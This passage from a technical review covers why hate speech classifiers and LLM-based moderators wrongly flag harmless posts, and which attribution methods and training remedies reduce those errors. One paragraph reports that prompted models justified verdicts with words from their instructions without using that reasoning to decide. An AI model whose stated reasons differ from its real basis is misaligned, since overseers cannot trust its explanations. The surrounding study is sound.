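The comparison is a little unfair to the systems. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not mention the author, which made the systems' task harder. Some systems were also used for a task they were not designed for. WildGuard, for example, classifies requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang counted its verdict "harmful" as "derogatory". Still, a platform that used these systems on ordinary posts would usually have to judge them without knowing who wrote them.

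A longer prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. The F1 score for finding reclaimed use rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems and fell for two, Llama 3 and WildChat. Such instructions do not change the output of WildGuard or LlamaGuard 3. The basic prompt included neither the definitions nor the assumption about the author, so the gains may come partly from the assumption.

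A higher F1 score also does not necessarily mean better classification. Adding an instruction that reclaimed language does not violate the policy raised ShieldGemma's F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, but labelling every post reclaimed would give an F1 of about 0.74 on this data. The instruction lowered the model's violation scores by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it helped the reclaimed posts more but also made the model more likely to miss real attacks.

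The models' written explanations changed more clearly. With the longer prompt, models justified their verdicts using words from the definitions, even when those words described the opposite verdict. For example, "reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in their explanations of why a slur was derogatory. A model can evidently write a reason that matches its instructions without using that reason to decide.

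GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024, as do most of the general models that Fasching and Lelkes tested. Newer models may do better, especially on negation and quotation, where the sentence itself contains the information needed to classify it. Reclaimed slurs are likely to remain harder, because an ambiguous post doesn't show who wrote it.

### Finding the word that raised the score

All these tests start from a suspicion about particular words or kinds of sentence. A tester who doesn't know why the classifier wrongly flagged a post can start from the post itself. The easiest method is to delete one word, send the text again and see how much the score falls. Doing this for every word gives a list of the words that mattered.

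Deletion can be misleading when two words have the same effect. Take the harmless post *Diese Diät nervt* ("this diet is annoying") and an invented classifier that has learned to associate both *Diät* and *nervt* with hate. It gives the following scores to the post and to every shorter version of it, and it flags anything above 0.5:

| Words in the text | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| Diese | 0.1 |
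| Diät | 0.7 |
| nervt | 0.6 |
| Diese, Diät | 0.7 |
| Diese, nervt | 0.6 |
| Diät, nervt | 0.8 |
| Diese, Diät, nervt | 0.8 |

Either *Diät* or *nervt* is enough on its own to get the post flagged, but deleting one word at a time makes it look as if neither matters much. Deleting *Diät* lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6, deleting *nervt* lowers it to 0.7, and the classifier still flags the post in both cases.

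Shapley values, which come from the theory of how players in a game should share their joint winnings, solve this problem. The words are the players, and the score is what they win together. The method starts with an empty text, adds the words one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each word raises the score when it arrives. Three words can arrive in six orders. In three of these orders, *Diät* comes before *nervt* and raises the score by 0.6. In the other three, it comes later and adds only 0.2. Its Shapley value is the average:

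(3 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.4

The same calculation gives *nervt* (3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.3. *Diese* never changes the score, so it gets 0. The three values add up to 0.7, which is the difference between the scores of the whole post and the empty text. The results of the deletion test add up to only 0.3.

For a text of n words, the general formula is:

φ(w) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ score(S with w) − score(S) ]

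The sum runs over every set S of words that does not contain w, and |S| is the number of words in S. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before w.

The number of possible sets doubles with each word. Three words have 8 sets, and a comment of 48 words, the average length in Civil Comments, has about 280 trillion. SHAP, the usual software for this purpose, therefore estimates the values from a sample of the sets. Even so, Hartmann and colleagues needed more than a million queries to explain the errors in two of their datasets, and for two of the services this took two weeks of continuous requests.

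They then looked for the words that contributed most to false positives. Some of the words near the top for each service were:

| Service | ToxiGen | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | homosexuality, caucasian, rites | coward, porn, rats |
| Google | weapon, mormon, hindu | tax, christians, gay |
| Microsoft | dumb, child, holy | gay, loser, arabic |
| OpenAI | gay, chinese, muslim | traitor, jews |
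| Perspective | terrorist, queer, black, are | gay, loser, coward |

Identity terms appear throughout the lists and make up 26 of the first 50 words for Google's service. The word "tax" is closer to the problem with *Diät*, since it is an ordinary word about money and politics. Its place on the list suggests that the service associates it with hate, but an outside test cannot show which training examples are responsible. The lists are also less reliable when there are few errors. Perspective wrongly flagged only about 47 of the harmless sentences in ToxiGen, so a word like "are" could be on its list by chance.

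Two of the researchers also read 928 of the wrongly flagged texts alongside their SHAP values. Roughly a third were neutral sentences that named a group or described discrimination or a stereotype. One of these reported a survey finding that Jews are the most discriminated-against religious group in the United States. According to the SHAP values, "Jews" and "discriminated" had raised Amazon's score. Others rejected a prejudice, such as a sentence saying that no evidence supports the belief that gay people are more prone to mental illness. But the researchers judged that 10% of OpenAI's supposed false positives and 13% of Perspective's were in fact hateful and had been mislabelled in the dataset.

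In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20,000 reader comments to detect toxicity and tested it on 4,000 others. The model was 94% accurate. It wrongly flagged 118 of the 3,684 harmless comments, about 3%, but these mistakes made up more than a third of the 314 comments it flagged.

In the false positives that Dhara and Sheth examined, SHAP occasionally identified a single swear word or political term as the trigger. One example was a sarcastic remark that Hillary Clinton enjoys looking down on the "deplorable masses". Some readers might well call the comment rude, but it was labelled non-toxic. Dhara and Sheth chose individual examples to illustrate the pattern and did not count how many of the 118 errors came from one word, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

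### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation made by hiding words shows how the score reacts to changed texts, which may not be how the model processed the original. Hiding words also produces unnatural texts. Hartmann and colleagues replaced each hidden word with a placeholder, and a service may react to the placeholder itself. The values for the remaining words then partly reflect how the model scores broken sentences.

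Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. Dhara and Sheth compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients gradually changes a neutral input into the real text and adds up how sensitive the score is to each word along the way. SHAP tended to concentrate the weight on a few striking words, while Integrated Gradients spread it over many. For one harmless comment, the words Integrated Gradients ranked highest included "away" and "to". The two methods define importance differently, so neither result is necessarily wrong, but a moderator who saw only one would get an incomplete picture. Dhara and Sheth note that researchers still debate how faithfully such explanations reflect the model, and that small changes to the input can make them unstable.

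This uncertainty also affects the analysis of the 928 texts, because the two researchers used the SHAP values to sort the texts by type of error. If the values highlighted the wrong word, the researchers may have put the text in the wrong category. They also left between 9% and 17% of cases undecided, depending on the service.

A tester can check an explanation with paired sentences. If SHAP attributes a false positive to "tax", the tester can replace that word with "rent" in the original post, change nothing else and see whether the flag disappears. Unlike a text with placeholders, the new post is one that somebody might write. If the flag remains, the explanation was incomplete, perhaps because another word would have been enough to cause it. If the flag disappears, and the same swap also removes it from a range of other harmless sentences about taxes, the tester has found a word that causes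 false positives in that service and can report it to the owner without knowing anything about the training data.

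## Training experiments: creating and removing word associations

Researchers who train their own classifier can test what gives a word its weight. They change the training examples or the learning rule, retrain the classifier and compare the errors.

### Harmless tweets from one political side

Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, deliberately biased the training data of a German classifier. They began with the tweets from the GermEval competitions of 2018 and 2019, of which 5,147 were offensive and 10,420 were not. They kept the offensive tweets and replaced the others with new tweets from left-wing accounts, from right-wing accounts or, as a neutral comparison, from Twitter's general stream. To find the partisan accounts, they picked seven profiles on each side, including politicians, youth organisations and extremist groups,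 and looked for users who had retweeted at least four of the seven. The new tweets had the same mix of topics as the old ones, so the main difference left was how each side writes about a topic.

When all the harmless tweets were replaced, the average F1 was 84.8% for the neutral data, 83.1% for the left-wing data and 78.7% for the right-wing data. Wich and colleagues do not report false positive rates. They also tested each classifier on the same kind of harmless tweets it had trained on, so the scores do not show how the left-wing classifier, for example, would classify other people's tweets.

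One tweet tested by Wich and colleagues says that Merkel would long be history if the people could elect the chancellor directly. The GermEval annotators had labelled it as not offensive. The right-wing classifier gave it a 0.10 probability of being offensive, the neutral one 0.35 and the left-wing one 0.96. According to the Shapley values, the word *Kanzler* (chancellor) raised the probability only in the left-wing classifier. The researchers traced this to the training data, where none of the left-wing tweets used as harmless examples contained *Kanzler*.

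This is the closest parallel to *Diät*, and the evidence for its cause is stronger. All three classifiers were trained on the same offensive tweets, so the difference must come from the harmless ones. But *Kanzler* added only 0.08 to the probability, compared with 0.31 for "Merkel" and 0.14 for *Volk* (people), so it did not cause the flag alone. The classifier was also a small neural network trained only on these tweets. A model first trained on a large body of ordinary German would probably have been less affected by the absence of one common word.

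The right-wing result is harder to interpret. Wich and colleagues labelled all the new tweets as harmless without reading them, assuming that members of a political network would have reported anything they considered hateful. But people who agree with a hateful tweet are unlikely to report it. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* also finds it unconvincing to treat political tweets only as non-toxic. If some of the right-wing tweets were in fact offensive, the classifier trained on them learned from wrong labels. It gave an offensive tweet that sneers at *Gutmenschen* ("do-gooders") a probability of only 0.09 of being offensive, while the other two classifiers narrowly flagged it. Wich and colleagues add that right-wing hate may be over-represented among the offensive tweets, which would make it harder to tell offensive tweets from harmless right-wing ones.

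The comparable change for a prompted language model is to its instructions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) assigns political personas to language models and has them classify whether a text is hate speech against a named group, using equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for each of ten groups. Because prompts leave the training data unchanged, this design separates the effect of a political slant from the effect of the training data.

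### Adding harmless examples

If a word appears too rarely in harmless examples, one remedy is to add more harmless examples that contain it. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) tried this at Jigsaw with a classifier for toxic comments, as described in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They had 127,820 labelled comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, so these figures imply that roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

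They drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added harmless texts until the affected terms were no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere. If N comments contain a word, T of them are toxic, and p is the toxic share of the whole dataset, the number of harmless texts to add is:

n = T/p − N

For "gay", N is about 640, T about 370 and p about 0.096, so n is about 3,200. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 texts for all terms combined, less than 4% of the original data. They balanced short and long comments separately, because toxic comments tend to be short. They took the new texts from Wikipedia articles and assumed these were harmless. When they had 1,000 of the texts labelled, 99.5% were harmless.

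To measure the effect, they put the identity terms into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …", which gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term t they calculated the false positive rate FPRₜ and compared it with the rate for all terms together:

gap = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The sum of the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of randomly chosen article texts, as a control, raised it slightly to 77.72. A sum over 51 terms cannot exceed 51 in a single run, so the totals presumably cover all ten runs of each version. In that case, the average gap fell from about 15 to about 10 percentage points. The corresponding sum for missed toxic sentences also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73, and the AUC on ordinary comments barely changed (0.960 before and 0.959 after).

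Like a word-swap test, the measure only compares groups with each other, so a classifier that flagged every harmless sentence would have a gap of zero. The gap also depends on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, pinned AUC, which tests each group's comments mixed with an equal number from the whole collection. In their invented example, a classifier gives unusually high scores to all comments containing "short", both toxic and harmless. It ranks the comments well within each group, with an AUC of 0.93, so the problem appears only when the groups are mixed. Dixon and others later described problems with pinned AUC. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by largely the same team, tests with real comments instead of templates.

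*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) proposes reweighting the existing examples to avoid the cost of collecting and labelling more. In Dixon's data, a harmless comment containing "gay" would have to count about 13 times as much as a toxic one to restore the balance. But the method relies on the roughly 270 harmless comments already in the data, and if these all cover the same few subjects, the classifier learns little about others. Reweighting cannot help when a word has no harmless examples, as with *Kanzler* in the left-wing data.

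### Deleting or masking listed words

Another option is to hide the words from the classifier during training. Ramponi and Tonelli did this with words they had judged to be spurious cues for hate on Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront. They listed identity words such as "muslim" and "women" separately from other words such as "people", "country" and "kids". For each platform, they fine-tuned BERT on the original posts, on posts with the listed words deleted, and on posts with every listed word replaced by the same placeholder. They expect the placeholder, which never occurs in the test posts, to absorb the association with hate, whereas deletion may shift the association to neighbouring words.

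They then tested each classifier on its own platform and on the other three. The table shows the average results for the four same-platform combinations and the twelve cross-platform combinations. The false positive rate covers only harmless posts that contain one of the listed identity words.

| Change to the training posts | False positive rate, same platform | False positive rate, other platforms | Macro F1, other platforms |
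|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 23.6% | 64.0 |
| Identity words deleted | 13.3% | 17.2% | 62.6 |
| Identity words masked | 9.1% | 11.8% | 62.0 |
| Other words deleted | 18.0% | 25.6% | 63.9 |
| Other words masked | 16.5% | 23.2% | 63.9 |

Masking the identity words halved the false positive rate, which fell in all twelve cross-platform tests. It fell most, from 40.2% to 11.6%, for the classifier trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront. But macro F1 also fell in eleven of the twelve tests. Since the classifiers were wrongly flagging fewer posts about these groups, this was most likely because they were missing more hate. Ramponi and Tonelli conclude that it is easier to make a classifier fairer to these groups than to make it work well on a new platform.

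Hiding the other words made no consistent difference. However, the false positive rates in the table come from posts with identity words, so they don't show whether hiding "people" or "kids" prevents false flags on posts about people or kids, which would be the relevant question for *Diät*.

### A penalty for relying on listed words

The drawback of deletion is that a classifier needs identity words to recognise an attack on a protected group. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, left the words in the text and penalised the classifier for relying on them too much. They trained a simple word-weighting classifier on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and picked 25 identity words from those with the highest weights. Then they fine-tuned BERT on the same posts with an extra term in the quantity that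 training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

The sum runs over the listed words in a post. φ(w) is the importance of the word w, measured as the average fall in the hate score when w is hidden, while a language model repeatedly fills in different words around it. φ(w) therefore measures what the word contributes by itself, regardless of its neighbours. The penalty applies only to this contribution, so the classifier can still learn that "Muslims" next to "vermin" is hateful. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

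To measure false positives, Kennedy and colleagues used 12,500 New York Times articles that included the listed words. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations, so they counted every flag as a mistake. The unchanged classifier flagged, for example, a sentence about ethnic hatred between Africans. The results are averages over ten training runs.

| Classifier trained on Gab posts | Articles wrongly flagged | Hateful Gab posts missed | Precision on Gab posts |
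|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 22.2% | 33.2% | 69.9% |
| Listed words deleted | 10.2% | 39.9% | 67.6% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 16.8% | 31.0% | 70.2% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 9.9% | 30.6% | 64.3% |

Deletion and the strong penalty both more than halved the wrong flags on articles, but deletion also made the classifier miss more hate speech. The strong penalty made the classifier fairer to journalists writing about black people or Muslims, but it lowered precision on Gab itself. By these averages, the classifier wrongly flagged about 107 of the 1,214 harmless Gab posts in the test without the penalty and about 143 with it. The weak penalty avoided this problem but removed only about a quarter of the wrong flags on articles.

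The results also varied a lot between runs. The unchanged classifier missed slightly more hate than the penalised versions, but this may be due to chance, because the standard deviation of its recall was 7 percentage points. In a second experiment with posts from Stormfront, the unchanged classifier flagged only 7.7% of the articles. The strong penalty reduced this to 4.6%, and deleting the words had almost no effect.

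### Rewriting examples to reverse the label

A drawback of adding texts from elsewhere is that they may differ from the hateful ones in style and topic as well as in hatefulness. Another approach is to edit a hateful post as little as possible to make it harmless, or the reverse. Since the two versions are otherwise the same, the classifier should learn what makes a post hateful.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found that training on rewritten posts can increase false positives. They compared hate speech and sexism classifiers trained only on original posts with classifiers trained on data in which rewritten versions replaced some of the originals. In the mixed data, about half the hate speech examples were rewrites, some making hateful posts harmless and others making harmless posts hateful. A quarter of the sexism examples were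 sexist posts rewritten to be harmless. The table gives the results for BERT on tweets that name a group and on sentences from HateCheck.

| Test | False positive rate, originals only | With rewrites | Hate or sexism missed, originals only | With rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets with identity words | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, tweets with gendered words | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
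| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck sentences about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

In three of the four tests, the classifier caught much more hate or sexism but also wrongly flagged more harmless texts. A word-weighting classifier wrongly flagged more harmless texts in all four. This increase is surprising for the sexism data, because all the added examples were harmless. Sen and colleagues think it depends on what the rewriters changed. The quickest way to make a sexist sentence harmless is often to replace the word for women. The original and the rewrite then differ only in that word, so training raises the word's weight, which the method was meant to lower.

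They sorted the rewrites into those that changed such words and those that changed something else, for example by adding a "not". Classifiers trained only on the first kind tended to have the highest false positive rates, and those trained on an equal mix did better. The one clear success was for hate speech on HateCheck, where the classifier trained with rewrites correctly passed sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" that the classifier trained on the originals had flagged.

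Some of the extra false positives come from flagging more posts. In the first row of the table, the classifier trained with rewrites flagged about 850 of the 1,490 tweets, up from about 660. Its precision rose slightly, from about 53% to 56%, although it became more likely to flag harmless tweets that name a group. Sen and colleagues did not adjust the threshold to bring the false positive rate back to its earlier level, so it is unclear how much of the gain in recall would have remained.

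### Explaining quotation to a language model

If a language model misses a distinction, its prompt can explain it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* for posts that repeat a hateful claim to reject it. The distinction is what philosophers call the difference between using words and mentioning them. For example, a person who writes that the charge of Jewish greed comes from medieval stereotypes mentions the charge but does not make it.

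The test paired hateful statements with experts' replies. GPT-4 caught 80% of the hateful statements but wrongly called 8.89% of the replies hate speech. It wrongly flagged 12.15% of replies defending Jewish people and 0.76% of those defending migrants. Perspective API's toxicity score led to false positives on 20% of the replies. When GPT-4 was asked whether a text used hateful language or only mentioned it, it mistook 20% of the mentions for uses. In a comparison that included replies to misinformation, the replies it got wrong on this task were more than three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those it got right.

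Gligorić and colleagues then tried several changes to the prompt:

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.89% | 80.00% |
| With examples of use and mention | 5.02% | 79.81% |
| With a definition and an instruction that mentioning is not hateful | 5.41% | 79.81% |
| With all of these and step-by-step reasoning | 1.55% | 77.61% |

The fullest prompt removed more than four fifths of the false positives and missed only a few more hateful statements. This is the best trade-off of any remedy in this section, but the sample was small. The reported reductions are consistent with a fall from 23 wrongly flagged replies to 4. Experts wrote the replies, so they are probably clearer than what ordinary users post. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that people could disguise hate speech as a reply to hate speech, and the new prompt might then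 let it through.

The method also suits models newer than GPT-4 that follow a written policy. In Chance and Chang's test of ShieldGemma, it worked less well for reclaimed slurs than for replies that quote hate, probably because those replies contain signs of disagreement that the model can find.

### Automatic methods and corrected labels

Most of these remedies require someone to specify which words or which distinction the classifier gets wrong. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested methods developed for other language tasks, some of which don't require this. They took about 86,000 tweets from the Founta data, combined the abusive and hateful ones into a single toxic class, and fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa.

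One method trains the main model together with a second, deliberately limited model that sees only the suspect words. This discourages the main model from learning what the limited model already predicts. Zhou and colleagues discard the limited model after training. Another method keeps only a third of the training tweets. It records the model's confidence on each tweet during training and discards, for example, the easy ones, which may be easy only because of a misleading word.

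| Training method | False positive rate, tweets with harmless identity words | False positive rate, tweets with swear words | F1 on all test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 64.7% | 92.3 |
| Limited second model, given swear words | 14.0% | 43.7% | 85.6 |
| Limited second model, given all suspect words | 11.2% | 44.6% | 86.9 |
| Only the hardest third of the tweets | 6.3% | 62.0% | 92.6 |

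Each method helped with one kind of word and did little for the other, and the second model lowered F1 by 5 to 7 points. Tweets containing slurs and reclaimed slurs had a false positive rate of about 86% under ordinary training, and this hardly changed when the model trained on fewer tweets. That rate is very uncertain because, judging from the figures, only about 14 of these 553 tweets were harmless.

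The methods did even less to reduce dialect bias. Among tweets whose authors had stated their race, the ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of those by African Americans and 7.2% of those by white people, a gap of 5.4 points. Training on the hardest third narrowed the gap only to 5.3 points.

Zhou and colleagues tried correcting the labels. They used the language model GPT-3 to translate tweets labeled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the translation non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The false positive rate for tweets in the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the gap between African American and white authors fell to 3.7 points, the best result on both measures. F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, so part of this loss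 may come from tweets that the annotators mislabeled and the classifier got right.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling the training data works better than removing bias from a model trained on bad labels, but their evidence covers only dialect. The method assumes that a tweet deserves the same label in both dialects, and they say this does not carry over to swapping single words such as identity terms. They agreed with 84% of the 50 new labels they checked, but advise against using the procedure in practice.

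Ramponi and Tonelli's later results partly answer the objection. They tested a filter of the same type, which kept the third of the training posts on which the model's predictions varied most. The average false positive rate on other platforms rose from 23.6% to 26.0%, which confirms that automatic filtering is unreliable. But masking a list of identity words halved the rate in the same experiments. The pessimism therefore seems right for methods that must detect the problem automatically, but too strong for methods that start from a known word.

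In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested another general method on static word embeddings, which represent each word by one fixed list of numbers. The method finds the direction in which words such as "he" and "she" differ and removes or shrinks this component in other words, so that "nurse" is no closer to one than to the other. The effect on false positives was mixed and varied between sets of embeddings. In one set, the classifier missed significantly more hate against women after both versions of the procedure. The result shows that making word representations more equal does not always make a classifier's decisions more equal, though it does not carry over directly to newer models that represent a word differently in each context.

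### What the remedies would do for the word "diet"

Dixon's 51 terms and Kennedy's 25 all name groups of people. Such a list would not include a word for dieting, so a classifier could get a perfect score on a test made from it and still flag every tweet with *Diät*. Kennedy and colleagues started from the classifier's own highest-weighted words, which might have included *Diät*, but kept only those that identify a group. Ramponi and Tonelli do have a category for other misleading words, but they ranked words by their average over four platforms. This lowers the rank of words specific to one collection, and complaints about a pay rise in one year are highly specific.

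The simplest way to fix the problem in Jaki and De Smedt's classifier is to add harmless tweets about dieting. If the letters *Diät* occurred in 60 tweets and 50 of these were labeled hateful, Dixon's formula would require 50/0.5 − 60 = 40 new tweets, since half of the whole dataset is hateful. Adding 40 tweets to a collection of 100,000 would hardly affect anything else. The perceptron learns only from its mistakes, so the new tweets should be ones it currently gets wrong. Some of them would have to be about members' pay to protect neutral news on that subject too.

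Deleting *Diät* from the training tweets would not help, because the weight came from the letters of *Diätenerhöhung*. The longer word needs to be deleted or masked instead. This should do little harm to detection, since tweets that attack refugees or Muslims contain other evidence of hate speech.

A penalty could target *Diät*. In the small example with one hateful tweet about the pay rise, hiding *Diät* lowers the score by 2, the combined weight of its two trigrams. The penalty would push that drop towards zero, while *Diätenerhöhung* could keep the 10 points from its other trigrams. Using a penalty would require replacing the perceptron with a training method that minimises a measured loss, such as logistic regression.

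Rewriting would help if the rewriters removed the abuse and kept the reference to the pay rise, so that the word appeared with both labels. If they removed the pay rise and left the rest, they would strengthen the association, as happened with the words for women. The instruction about use and mention does not apply to a tweet announcing a diet, because the tweet quotes nothing hateful. It could help somebody who quotes an abusive tweet about politicians' pay in order to criticise it. A prompt could also explain both meanings of *Diäten*, but the model has probably learned them already.

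Relabelling may be the best place to start, because Jaki and De Smedt labelled tweets by the account that posted them, and nobody had checked most of the tweets. One person could read all the tweets containing *Diätenerhöhung* in an afternoon and relabel the ordinary grumbling as harmless. If most of the tweets were grumbling, the word would stop predicting hate, and the classifier would not need tweets about dieting as harmless examples. It would still need harmless examples if most of the tweets were hateful, since their labels would then be right.

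Somebody could first find the word by following Wich and colleagues, who took a tweet that one classifier had got wrong, looked at the Shapley values and then counted how often *Kanzler* appeared in the training data. The same steps would lead from a flagged tweet about a diet to the complaints about a pay rise, if somebody noticed the flag.

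## Classifiers run on ordinary posts: how many flags are wrong

Hate speech is usually far more common in test data than on a platform. Half of the tweets in Jaki and De Smedt's data and more than two thirds of the HateCheck sentences count as hateful. Among ordinary posts the share is below one in a hundred, so a classifier that does well in a test can be wrong about nearly every post it flags. To find out how often flags are wrong, researchers have to collect posts without searching for particular words or accounts, and read them.

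### One day of tweets

For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled from all tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four countries where people mainly tweet in English, 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neither. On average 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and in German 1.0% were. The definition of hateful included attacks on people for their politics, such as a tweet calling the Greens vermin, and these made up 66% of the hateful tweets in German.

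The same team's 2026 audit of Twitter's moderation sampled 540,000 tweets from that day. For each language and country, the researchers took 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 favouring tweets that had attracted likes, replies and retweets. Three annotators again labelled each tweet, this time under Twitter's own policy, which did not protect people on the basis of their politics. The hateful share averaged 0.29% across the eight languages and was 0.25% in German, where the random sample contained 74 hateful tweets.

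The labels are not perfect. One of the researchers checked only the tweets that at least one annotator had marked as hateful. If all three annotators missed a hateful tweet, it counts as harmless, and a classifier that flags it appears to be wrong. There are so few hateful tweets that a handful of such cases would noticeably change the results.

### The same error rates on a million tweets

The base rate is the share of posts that are hateful before anyone applies a classifier. Together with the classifier's recall and false positive rate, it determines the precision:

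precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Jaki and De Smedt's classifier had a recall of about 84% and, judging from its balanced test set, a false positive rate of about 15.7%. Suppose both rates stay the same on a million tweets, of which 2,900 (0.29%) are hateful and 997,100 are harmless. The classifier correctly flags about 2,435 of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags about 157,000 of the harmless ones. Only about 1.5% of its flags are then correct, compared with 84% in the balanced test. Its precision falls because there are now 344 harmless tweets for every hateful one.

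The next table keeps the recall at 84% and lowers the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Harmless tweets flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 15.7% | 157,000 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 49,900 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 9,970 | 20% |
| 0.24% | 2,390 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 71% |

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, four out of five flags would be wrong. For half of its flags to be right, the classifier would have to make about 1/65 as many false positives as Jaki and De Smedt's figures imply.

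The calculation is only an illustration, because the two studies define hate differently. Jaki and De Smedt's definition includes offensive but lawful tweets, which are much more common than tweets that break Twitter's hate speech policy. At the 1.0% base rate that Tonneau and colleagues found in German with political hate included, precision rises to about 5%. Weissenbacher and Kruschwitz found 17 hateful or offensive tweets in a random 100 that mentioned members of the German parliament, and at that rate precision would be about 52%. The false positive rate could also be lower on everyday tweets, which may be easier to classify than those in Jaki and De Smedt's test, where many of the harmless tweets came from politicians, who discuss the same subjects as the far-right accounts.

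The 2026 audit assumes that a Twitter user reads about 200 tweets a day, which works out at roughly one hateful tweet every two days. If the platform hid every tweet flagged by a classifier with 84% recall and a 1% false positive rate, this reader would be spared most of the hateful tweets but would miss about two harmless ones a day. Someone who writes 20 harmless tweets a week would have one hidden every five weeks on average. But if the classifier has learned that *Diät* is a sign of hate, someone who tweets about their diet every day will be flagged far more often than that.

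### Which tweets the classifiers get wrong

Both studies tested publicly available classifiers and measured them by average precision. To calculate it, one ranks the tweets by score, finds the precision at each hateful tweet (the share of tweets down to that point that are hateful) and averages the results. If the only two hateful tweets rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, so the average precision is 75%. A random order gives an average precision close to the base rate.

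The gap between tests and real tweets was large. Tonneau and colleagues report these figures for German:

| Test posts | Best freely available classifier | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Existing hate speech datasets | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| HateCheck sentences | 97.2% | 96.0% |
| Random tweets | 19.3% | 18.8% |

Part of the fall occurs because hate is much rarer in the German tweets than in HateCheck. A random order would score around 70% on HateCheck and about 1% on the tweets. A classifier with a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 1% on both would have a precision above 99% on HateCheck and about 46% on the tweets. The drop from 97.2% to 19.3% therefore measures how much less a moderator can trust a flag, not how much worse the classifier became at telling hate from other speech.

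The supplement to the 2026 audit gives the figures under Twitter's narrower policy. Perspective API had the highest average precision in all eight languages.

| Language | Hateful share of tweets | Highest average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 31% |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 28% |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 21% |
| German | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 0.19% | 11% |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 8% |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 8% |
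| Turkish | 0.50% | 2% |

The German figure is nearly 50 times what a random order would score, but most of the tweets near the top of the list are still not hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. Even with the broader definition, Tonneau and colleagues found none at which both exceeded 50%. These estimates are rough because the random sample contains only 32 to 181 hateful tweets per language.

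The researchers also gave the tweets to GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI, with a prompt that defined hate speech and told the model to treat posts that were merely offensive, political or profane as harmless. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but at very low precision. It may still have judged most tweets correctly, because so few tweets are hateful. At this base rate, a model that catches 90% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless ones has a precision below 12%. Newer models may do better, but a model with 90% recall would need a false positive rate below about 0.3% for most of its flags to be right.

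Offensive tweets that attack no protected group were the largest source of error. On average across languages, they made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores. They contain many of the same swear words as hateful tweets and are much more common, with ratios in *HateDay* ranging from 2.5 to 1 in French to 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

Tweets that quoted hate came next, including a highly scored one that asked whether a certain political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Other tweets would have been hateful with a few letters changed, such as one calling emigration a catastrophe. In German, *Auswanderung* (emigration) and *Einwanderung* (immigration) share their last nine letters, so a classifier like Jaki and De Smedt's would find seven of each word's ten trigrams in the other. Some replies might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the tweet they answered.

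Harmless everyday words like *Diät* are not among these main causes, which is some evidence that they are a smaller problem than insults and quotations in a general stream of tweets. But the researchers read only the non-hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking, where tweets usually contain several suspicious words. A tweet with one misleading word may rank lower and still exceed a platform's threshold.

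### Chess comments

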